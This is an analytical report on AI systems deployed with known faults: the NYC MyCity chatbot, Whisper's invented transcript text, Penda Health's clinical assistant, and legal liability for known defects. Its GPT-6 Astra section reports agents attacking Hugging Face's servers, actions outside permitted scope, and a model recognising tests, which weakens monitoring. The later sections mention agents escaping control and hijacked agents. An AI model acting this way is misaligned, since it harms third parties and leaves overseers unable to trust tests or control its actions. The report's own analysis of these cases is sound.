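Planting errors in ordinary work would also let the insurer measure the clerks' catch rate. If it mixed 100 known errors into a month's letters and clerks caught 40, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 31% to 50%. Software must stop letters with planted errors from going out. The errors should resemble those that get past the automatic checks, because obvious misspellings would inflate the measured rate.

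Giving reviewers a second opinion from AI has had mixed results. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which programmers carried out 72 reviews of code containing planted faults. Those who started from a ChatGPT review found no more of the serious faults than those who worked alone. In law, GPT-5 detected 84.4% of the citation errors planted by Liu and colleagues, but its overall score implies that more than half of its warnings were false alarms. Such a tool might still help a lawyer who would otherwise check nothing.

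Explanations and warnings are less reliable remedies. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing the reasons for an AI's answer does not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong answers. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which developers kept over-relying on AI despite explicit warnings. In its own small pilot, eight doctoral students produced two superficial security fixes by hand and none with AI. This result is more favourable, but the difference could easily be chance.

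Choosing the right cases for human review can matter as much as improving how reviewers read them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The system that needed less review was presumably better at identifying which of its cases were doubtful.

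### Does review mainly move the blame?

Critics argue that a human reviewer often protects the organisation more than its customers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites M. C. Elish's well-known paper *Moral crumple zones*, whose title compares the person operating an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, that person takes the blame, even if they had little chance of preventing the failure.

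The insurer could easily create such a job by giving all 10,000 letters to one full-time clerk, who would have less than a minute for each. It could then tell a customer that a person had approved the letter, and discipline the clerk for missing the error. The Post Office similarly held sub-postmasters responsible for shortfalls they had no means of investigating.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of AI-written code becomes a "rubber stamp" and that AI agents should take over the job. However, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those made by people. Adoption does not directly measure quality, but the gap gives little support to the claim that AI already reviews code as well as people do.

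The criticism also doesn't apply equally to all human review. Even a 25% catch rate means some patients get the right advice, and Mosier's experiment suggests that responsibility can make people check more carefully. It can only do so if the reviewer can act on a doubt. A clerk needs the complete file, enough time to read it and the authority to stop a letter without missing a productivity target. The insurer needs to know the clerks' measured catch rate, so that it doesn't count a letter as safe just because someone signed it.

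## What happened to deployments that ran with known faults?

New York City, American hospitals, a chain of clinics in Kenya and OpenAI have all deployed AI systems that they knew sometimes failed. As safeguards, the city posted a disclaimer, the hospitals had clinicians approve the notes their systems wrote, the clinics let staff reject the system's advice, and OpenAI relied on better training and extra monitoring. The city eventually shut its system down, while the clinics' tool may spread to other countries.

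### New York's MyCity chatbot

In September 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In early 2024, the newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY found that following its answers could lead people to break the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, the bot said that employers could take a cut of workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with government housing vouchers. It also said that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and it got the minimum wage wrong.

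The mayor at the time, Eric Adams, promised to fix the problems and kept the bot online. The city added a notice that users should not treat the bot's responses as legal or professional advice. It also improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the bot would answer. But in March 2025 it expanded the bot to cover general questions about government services from the city's 311 information line.

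A disclaimer of this kind tells users that some answers are wrong but not which ones, so a restaurant owner who has to check every answer against the city's rules gains little by asking the bot.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, published on 30 December 2025, covers the office that ran the chatbot as part of MyCity, a project to bring the city's online services together. The auditors and the office disagreed about how well the chatbot worked, mainly because they calculated their rates from different totals.

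| Measure | City's figure | Auditors' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Over 95% of the prompts recorded | 84.8% to 92.7% of the questions asked (August 2025) |
| Negative feedback | About 2.25% of all responses | 71.4% of the users who gave a rating (July and August 2025) |

Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August, and 70 people rated an answer, 50 of them negatively. Those same 50 negative ratings come to 71% of the people who gave a rating, but 2.3% when divided by all questions. The auditors objected that the city's method of dividing by all questions counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors' 71% may overrepresent annoyed users, if they are more likely to rate an answer, though the auditors did not apply that figure to all users. Because about 97% of questions went unrated, neither percentage shows how many people were unhappy.

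The two accuracy figures differ because the city divided by the prompts in its records, which were fewer than the questions users had asked. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, the system records 900 of them, and 860 answers are accurate. The accuracy rate is 95.6% when calculated from the recorded questions but 86% when calculated from all questions. If the city's rate was exactly 95%, the auditors' range implies that between 2% and 11% of questions were missing from the city's total. If its rate was higher, more were missing. The city also left out answers it had marked "Room for Improvement".

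The city reported nearly zero hallucinations, yet most of the users who rated the bot were dissatisfied. The bot's refusals help to explain how both could be true, because a refusal leaves the user without help but contains no invented information. One of the city's own reports analysed 48 questions that the bot should have answered. The bot did not answer 23 of them, including who the mayor was and how to apply for childcare. When asked about matters such as rubbish collection or business licences, it sometimes replied that it covered only New York City government topics.

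The bot was also inconsistent. When the auditors asked where a restaurant could leave its rubbish, it refused to answer the first time and gave a detailed answer the second. It also gave a detailed answer to a question about summer camps "for 5 year old kid", but not when the phrase was reordered as "for kid 5 year old". The auditors pointed out that this could particularly disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English.

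The Office of Technology and Innovation disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations. It put the bot's accuracy at 95% to 99% and said it already tested for weaknesses, supplying a one-page summary of a 2023 test as evidence. Officials also argued that generative AI does not always give consistent answers. That is a good reason to measure how often the answers vary, but the city's report for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent responses.

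A change of mayor ended the dispute. In early 2026 Zohran Mamdani, who had succeeded Adams and was looking for savings, called the bot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' reports and suggested cutting it. The city had taken the bot down by 4 February, about two years after learning of its illegal advice. Neither the audit nor The Markup's report counts the businesses that acted on that advice.

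### Invented passages in medical transcripts

Whisper, a speech-to-text model that OpenAI released in September 2022, is usually accurate but sometimes adds sentences that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happened in 13,140 clips averaging ten seconds each. The clips came from interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

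The researchers ran every clip through Whisper twice in spring 2023. Software picked out clips whose two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said, and the researchers checked these by hand. They found invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added a different piece of a recipe each time. The true rate was probably higher, because this method misses invented text that was the same in both runs.

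About 38% of the Whisper transcripts with invented text contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, a made-up health condition or a false web link. Invented text appeared in 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of other clips. Long pauses seem to be part of the reason, since Whisper tended to fill silence with words.

In December 2023, after an update, Whisper still produced invented text for only 12 of the 187 clips. Chance alone cannot explain the drop, because the researchers' totals imply that 125 of the clips had failed in both spring runs.

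Buyers also had alternatives. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced no comparable invented text on the 187 clips. This comparison favours the rivals because the researchers selected clips on which Whisper had failed. The rivals may have had faults on other recordings.

OpenAI warned users not to rely on Whisper in "high-risk domains", but it reached hospitals through other companies' products, as Burke and Schellmann reported in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (2024). One such company, Nabla, adapted Whisper to medical language and built a tool that transcribed and summarised consultations. By October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits.

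Nabla knew that Whisper could invent text and said it was addressing the problem. It required clinicians to edit and approve each note, although it said this could change. It also erased the original recordings for "data safety reasons". A doctor who still remembers the visit might notice an invented medicine, but without the recording nobody could settle a dispute about it months later. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told Burke and Schellmann, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." In the Horizon case, Fujitsu's audit data eventually cleared the sub-postmaster at Lepton, but a patient with a false sentence in their notes would have no equivalent record to check it against.

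The 1.4% rate for short clips is also a poor guide to how often transcripts of whole visits contain invented text. A ten-minute conversation contains 60 ten-second clips. If each had an independent 1.4% chance of producing invented text, about 57% of such conversations would contain some. The length of the recordings may be why a University of Michigan researcher found invented text in eight out of every ten transcripts of public meetings. Nabla's rate could have been far lower, because it had adapted the model and OpenAI had improved Whisper, but outsiders could not check this against what was said in the visits.

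Microsoft still advises caution in high-risk domains in *openai-whisper-large*, a catalogue entry for developers last updated in April 2025. Hospitals have kept using AI to write notes. In the more recent audits that Fox and colleagues cited, most of the errors were omissions, which clinicians approving the notes are less likely to catch than other errors.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, cite a 2025 pilot trial in Japan that compared notes written using a language model, with a clinician involved, to notes written by clinicians alone. The notes written using the model were better in every respect the trial assessed, with no loss of accuracy. But a pilot trial is unlikely to detect fabricated details if they are rare.

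### Penda Health's clinical assistant

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and often have no specialist to consult. In February 2024 Penda gave them a tool called AI Consult. When an officer clicked a button, the tool sent the visit notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displayed the model's advice, which the officer could follow or ignore.

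Penda's own quality team checked 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice. A panel of Kenyan doctors later reviewed 1,469 uses of the tool between July and September 2024 for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The panel found hallucinations in 50 (3.4%) and potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%).

Chance is unlikely to explain this difference. Penda's team could assess 99 of its 100 cases (the other had too little documentation), and if the true rate of harmful advice were 7.8%, an audit of 99 cases would find none only about once in 3,000 attempts. The doctors probably applied a stricter standard than Penda's team. They rated only 37 of the 115 cases as major safety concerns, and an audit that counted only such cases would have had about an 8% chance of finding none.

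Clinicians fully or partly followed the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). Their own first notes contained a safety concern in 547 of the 1,469 cases, and the tool's advice led them to remove or reduce the risk in only 118 of these (22%). Clinicians therefore seem to have been much more willing to accept bad advice than good advice.

Part of this gap may have a less worrying explanation, which is that clinicians can often follow the tool's bad advice by doing nothing, whereas good advice usually requires a change. When the researchers re-examined the major concerns, most were omissions, such as the tool endorsing a mistaken treatment already in the clinician's notes. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the tool's advice.

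In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that checks notes automatically while the clinician works. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for a moderate concern and a red alert for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but does not have to change the decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied this version in nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. For the other half, Penda ran it in "shadow mode", recording its alerts without showing them to the clinicians. Doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to. The table compares the reduction in errors during the first month with the reduction after Penda began coaching clinicians to use the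 tool.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The first month's reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool were leaving red alerts unresolved almost as often as those who could not see them. Penda then appointed experienced users in each clinic to coach their colleagues and showed clinicians how their use of the alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from between 35% and 40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians who could not see the alerts. Penda had also made the tool faster during the first month, so coaching may not explain the whole drop.

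After coaching began, the tool prevented about one treatment error per 14 visits. Given the 12.7% reduction, this implies that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to about 49%. The absolute rates are rough, because doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which had an interest in the result, funded the study, selected the doctors who rated the notes and employed several of the authors.

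Agweyu and colleagues ran a randomised trial from April to July 2025, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, to test whether fewer errors in the notes meant healthier patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

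Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. It quotes Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, as saying that such failures are very rare in primary care. A trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

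The trial did find better notes. Kenyan family doctors who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. The trial's safety reviewers linked none of the serious adverse events to the tool. With no such event among the 4,693 patients analysed in the tool group, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about one in 1,560. A clinic network with 400,000 visits a year could therefore have up to 256 serious harms a year from the tool that this trial was too small to detect.

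The expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It considered 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20% of cases, partly followed it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. The panel thought their choice was justified only 28% of the time. Letting clinicians decide protects patients from bad advice only when clinicians can tell it from good advice, and these figures suggest they often could not or did not have time to.

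The tool nevertheless has supporters. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told reporters that an alert about a baby's raised heart rate led to the discovery of a heart defect Njeri would otherwise have missed. Njeri finds about half of the recommendations helpful and the rest seldom wrong. The model costs about four cents per patient, and Mateen is working to bring the tool to health systems in other countries. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon in Nairobi who was not involved in the trial, warned that even approved AI can cause harm and that oversight must continue.

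### OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of the company's own scale for cybersecurity risk. With suitable tools, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

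OpenAI's main argument for releasing Astra anyway was that it was better aligned, meaning that it kept more reliably to what its developers and users had authorised. The company sees alignment as the main protection against misbehaviour and monitoring as an extra layer. In tests, Astra was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope of its task. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

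The company also argued that Astra was safer in ordinary use because it was more resistant to jailbreaks and had better results on prompt injection, workplace tasks and harmful requests. A customer who stayed with Sol because it was easier to monitor would have missed these improvements.

As safeguards, OpenAI had extended monitoring for misbehaviour to all outside use of Astra that involved tools, although this took considerable computing power. Within the company, it isolated the model more strictly, encrypted its weights and required alignment tests before staff could use it. It paused work that did not yet meet the new requirements. The internal monitoring system alerts people who can stop a task.

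Critics replied that the main argument relied on tests that had become less trustworthy. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, called the release irresponsible, partly because Astra often recognised that it was being tested. For this reason, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

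Other evidence also worried them. Weeks before the release, OpenAI's agents had attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute simulated similar conditions, and Astra again took actions outside its permitted scope. The institute noted that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, so it might have behaved differently in a real one. Some misbehaviours had fallen from a high rate to almost zero, but this did not reassure Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He thought the drop suggested that OpenAI had suppressed individual problems without removing their cause.

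Two OpenAI employees also expressed concern publicly. One of them, the safety researcher Tomek Korbak, said there was currently no good substitute for this kind of monitoring in the company's strategy.

The critics' case is strongest where OpenAI's two protections depend on each other. Suppose a model misbehaves in ten out of a million tasks and the monitor misses 20% of these cases, leaving two undetected. If a new model misbehaves half as often but the monitor misses 40%, two still go undetected. The number of flags can fall because a model behaves better or because the monitor misses more, so halving the flags is weaker evidence of improvement for a model that is harder to monitor.

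But the critics have not shown that Astra was more dangerous overall than Sol. Astra's better resistance to attackers, for example, does not depend on monitoring its reasoning. The disagreement is largely about how much weight to give improvements that people can measure well when another risk has become harder to measure.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised at the launch that the company would "withhold scaling" if its ability to monitor alignment fell below a certain level. Transformer pointed out that Pachocki did not specify the level. Six days later, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests. On 29 September it added a section on dots, its always-on agents, to the system card.

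### Measurement, alternatives and the power to stop

Of the four organisations, only Penda measured outcomes both with and without its system. This comparison matters because its clinicians made many mistakes on their own, so a tool that sometimes gave harmful advice could still reduce the total number of mistakes. Without such a comparison, New York could not tell whether its bot, even if it was 95% accurate, left business owners better informed than the city's website would have. Nabla's users could not check old notes against recordings, and OpenAI compared Astra with Sol partly through tests whose reliability was in question.

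An insurer could copy Penda's shadow mode at little risk. For a month, its assistant would draft a reply to every customer while clerks wrote the real ones without seeing the drafts. An independent reader could then count the errors in both. An assistant that makes material errors in 2% of its letters does better than clerks who make them in 3%, but has four times the error rate of clerks who make them in 0.5%. The total should include the letters that the assistant declined to write, whereas in New York some questions were left out.

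A fault also does more harm when people cannot avoid the system. Business owners in New York could still use the city's websites, so they lost little when the bot closed. Njeri's team sees five or six patients an hour, often without a specialist to call, and would lose more if Penda withdrew its tool. Hospitals could choose another transcription service, but patients had a choice only if someone asked them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, could refuse to let a health network share the audio of a child's appointment because the network gave her a consent form. Companies that use Astra can choose another model, but the people who receive its emails or whose data it handles usually have no say.

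All four organisations could stop their own systems, but that did not ensure that anyone would. New York could have switched off its bot on the day the newsrooms published their findings. The officials who defended it had promised that it would improve, and it closed only when people who had made no such promise took office. At Penda, clinicians can reject individual pieces of advice, and managers review every report of possible harm to patients. OpenAI's staff can halt a task inside the company, but a customer who loses confidence in Astra can stop only its own use of the system.

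An operator's ability to stop using a faulty system also depends on having another way to do the work. Penda's clinicians can treat patients without AI Consult, as half of them did during the study. If the insurer dismisses the clerks who used to write its letters, it may be unable to switch off the assistant a year later, however many errors it discovers.

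## How does knowing about a defect change legal responsibility?

Once the insurer has discovered an error in its assistant's letters, a customer who loses money because of a later letter can argue that the insurer knew this would happen. How much that argument helps depends on the country and the type of claim. Under some laws, a company is liable even if it did not know about the error.

### Foreseeable harm

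In common-law countries such as the US, Britain and Canada, a company is negligent if it owes someone a duty of care and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm it should have foreseen. The claimant does not have to prove that anyone at the company actually foresaw the harm. An entry in the company's defect register that records 30 wrong deductibles a month establishes that the harm was foreseeable, and the dispute is then about whether the company did enough to prevent it.

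American judges sometimes approach that question with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. If each of the 30 wrong deductibles costs a customer $250, the expected loss is $7,500 a month. Software that compares each draft with the customer's file should cost much less than that, so the insurer would struggle to defend leaving it out. The formula would not require the insurer to have clerks read every letter, because that would cost more than twice the losses it prevented. So the insurer can also use the measurements that prove it knew about the defect to justify omitting a particular check. Courts do not apply the formula mechanically, though, and it is much harder to use when the possible loss is someone's life.

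A company that can't remove a danger may still have a duty to warn people about it. A specific warning, such as "Check the deductible in this letter against your policy schedule", helps customers more than a general disclaimer like the one on New York's chatbot. Even a good warning does not excuse a company from taking reasonable precautions itself.

Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI combined several types of claim. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists ten counts, five of which are in this table. The second column gives the role knowledge usually plays in American law, though this varies between states.

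| Claim | What the claimant must show about knowledge |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The company should have foreseen the harm |
| Gross negligence | The company consciously disregarded a serious danger |
| Strict liability for a design defect | Usually nothing, because the claim concerns how dangerous the product is |
| Strict liability for failure to warn | Experts knew of the danger or could have discovered it |
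| Fraudulent misrepresentation | The company knew its statement was false, or did not care whether it was true |

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for C$794.98 and C$845.38 and applied for the reduced fare within the week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page stating this policy.

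Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that reasonably relying on the statement caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada did not explain why a customer should check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

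Rivers held Air Canada liable because it had not taken reasonable care, without finding that it had known about the error when Moffatt bought the tickets. On 8 February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Another customer who got the same answer that March would have had a stronger case than Moffatt.

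Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so the case may not have involved a language model at all. The airline also relied on contract terms that it did not produce, so Rivers rejected that defence. The case leaves open whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline. Steve Hedley called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial in an email discussion among academic lawyers (Daly, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Another participant questioned whether such a disclaimer would hold against a consumer.

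A disclaimer helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case decided in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim and did not publish it. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong and a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the statement as fact. The court also held that OpenAI's general awareness of such errors did not prove fault. Moffatt had much less reason for doubt, having asked an airline about its own fares.

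Courts have been stricter with lawyers, who have a professional duty to check what they file. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers said he had not known that ChatGPT could invent cases. The judge found bad faith, largely because the lawyers had stood by the cases after others questioned them. In June 2025, the High Court in London warned in *Ayinde v Haringey* that guidance to lawyers was not enough and that the leaders of firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical steps. More than 1,000 filings with AI fabrications are now on record, so a lawyer can hardly claim that the defect is unknown.

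### Duties that the EU has postponed

The EU's AI Act requires companies to find out about defects and pass that knowledge on. Its main rules on this apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit assessment. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate and give deployers the information they need. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act doesn't set a numerical limit.

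Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, which should make it harder to appoint a reviewer merely to take the blame. If a deployer has reason to believe that following the instructions could still endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

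None of these three articles applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment deferring many high-risk duties took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm VdA, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the requirements began. Since August 2025, vendors of new general-purpose models have had a separate duty to document a model's capabilities and limitations for companies that build it into their own AI systems.

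The insurer may never fall under the high-risk rules. The Act's list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but probably not drafting letters about home claims. A duty can still arise under ordinary negligence or contract law, which already applies.

### Liability without fault

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective software, even if they were not careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, so a model released in September probably stays under the older rules unless its vendor substantially modifies it. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, state that software counts as a product even when customers use it over the internet, and that AI providers count as manufacturers (European Union, *Directive of the European Parliament and of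 the Council*, 2024).

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Failure | Does the Directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| An invented medicine in a transcript leads to a patient's injury | Yes, if the claimant shows that the product was defective and caused the injury |
| A hijacked agent destroys someone's family photographs | Yes, if recovering them costs money or is impossible |
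| The same agent leaks someone's bank details | Not by itself, though data-protection law may apply |
| A wrong deductible costs a customer $250 | No, because this is purely a financial loss |

The case in the first row may be harder to prove than it looks, because the recitals exclude "information" from the definition of a product. Courts may have to decide whether an invented sentence is a software fault or only bad information.

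A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that, while it controlled the product, the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A vendor that has published failure rates for prompt injection could not use this defence. Not knowing about the defect would not be enough either, because the test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company itself knew. The Directive has no equivalent defence for defects that could not be repaired.

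That doesn't make the vendor liable for every failure. It could argue that the public is not entitled to expect complete resistance to prompt injection, since vendors openly admit that they have no full solution. The recitals limit this argument, because warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe and a manufacturer can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". An attacker's role in causing the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim either. A vendor that can't remove the defect therefore has good reason to limit what the product can do, for example by preventing an agent from permanently deleting files.

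A deployer can also count as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on the product or substantially modifies it. The victim can then claim the full amount from either company, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other. No contract can remove the victim's rights.

When victims can use these rules depends on their country, because a directive generally binds private companies only through national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the directive into law with less than four months left before the deadline. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known public progress. National rules will also differ. Finland, for example, will still not let manufacturers defend themselves by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect.

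### Contracts and insurance

Between companies, contracts can still determine who pays. Vendors' terms commonly limit the vendor's liability and require customers to check output. In its consumer terms of December 2024, OpenAI told users not to rely on output as their only source of factual information and capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater.

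Business contracts often use a similar 12-month cap. If the insurer pays $2,000 a month for its model, it could recover at most $24,000 from the vendor under such a cap, even if a hijacked assistant sent an $80,000 claim payment to a thief. The insurer would still owe the customer the $80,000. It could negotiate a higher cap for defects that the vendor knew about but did not disclose, but a vendor that publishes its known defects would rarely have to pay under that clause.

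A company's liability insurance may not cover harm caused by its AI system. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, began offering optional clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. The law firm Reed Smith advises companies to check their product liability, cyber and professional liability policies for exclusions too.

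A known defect makes insurance harder to arrange because insurance works best for losses that may or may not happen, and 30 wrong letters a month are a predictable cost. The company may also have to disclose the defect when it applies for cover, and the insurer may refuse to pay if it later finds an undisclosed defect in the company's register. Disclosure can raise the premium, but a low measured error rate after a workaround is the best argument for reducing it.

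### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also dispute claims that it is trustworthy and reliable.

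What OpenAI knew is central to the states' lawsuits against it. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states say the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people into believing it tested ChatGPT adequately. They also accuse OpenAI of failing to disclose known risks properly, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The complaints cite whistleblowers' warnings and OpenAI's own admissions about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works.

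OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" but that "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It promised further safeguards and called for industry-wide policies. Fortune notes that all the alleged incidents may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, though the states doubt that this version is safer.

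The argument that no system is perfect may help OpenAI against a claim that it should have prevented every harmful reply. It is weaker against the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told the public compared with what it knew. OpenAI's published system cards could help it answer that charge, because they disclose many failures and their rates. The states could reply that few parents read them.

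### The register as evidence

All this gives a company's lawyers reason to worry about a known-issue register. Claimants quote companies' own words against them. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) uses OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It cites OpenAI's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks and the company's admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

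A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the insurer to discuss defects by phone and write little down. A competitor that never measured its error rate would have no record of it for a claimant to find. The law can thus leave a company that looked for its defects worse off than one that didn't.

But keeping no records of defects protects a company less than it may seem to. Negligence covers what a company should have known, and vendors have already told every deployer that language models invent facts. A company without a register can at most deny knowing what triggers the defect and how often it occurs. It also loses its best evidence of care. Air Canada gave the tribunal no evidence of how it had tested or maintained its chatbot. When the airline failed to produce evidence about the correct fare, Rivers assumed that the evidence would not have helped it.

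Withholding an existing register is riskier still, as the Post Office found with Horizon's error log. Under the EU's new liability rules, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claim looks plausible. If the defendant fails to comply, the court must presume the product defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. The EU expects this evidence to include documents that the defendant compiles from its existing records, so leaving defect information scattered across emails offers little protection. Sending every entry through the legal department may not keep it secret either. Reed Smith warns that many EU countries do not protect communications with in-house lawyers from disclosure.

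Whether a register helps a company in court depends on what the company did after each entry. The insurer learned about the old deductible on 6 October. If it installed its filter on 10 November, the register would help it against a customer misled in September, because it shows that the insurer discovered the defect later. It would also help against a customer misled in December, because it shows a tested precaution. It would hurt the insurer most against a customer misled in late October, when the insurer knew about the error and was still sending the letters. The insurer could have avoided this by having clerks write the letters about amended policies until the filter was ready.

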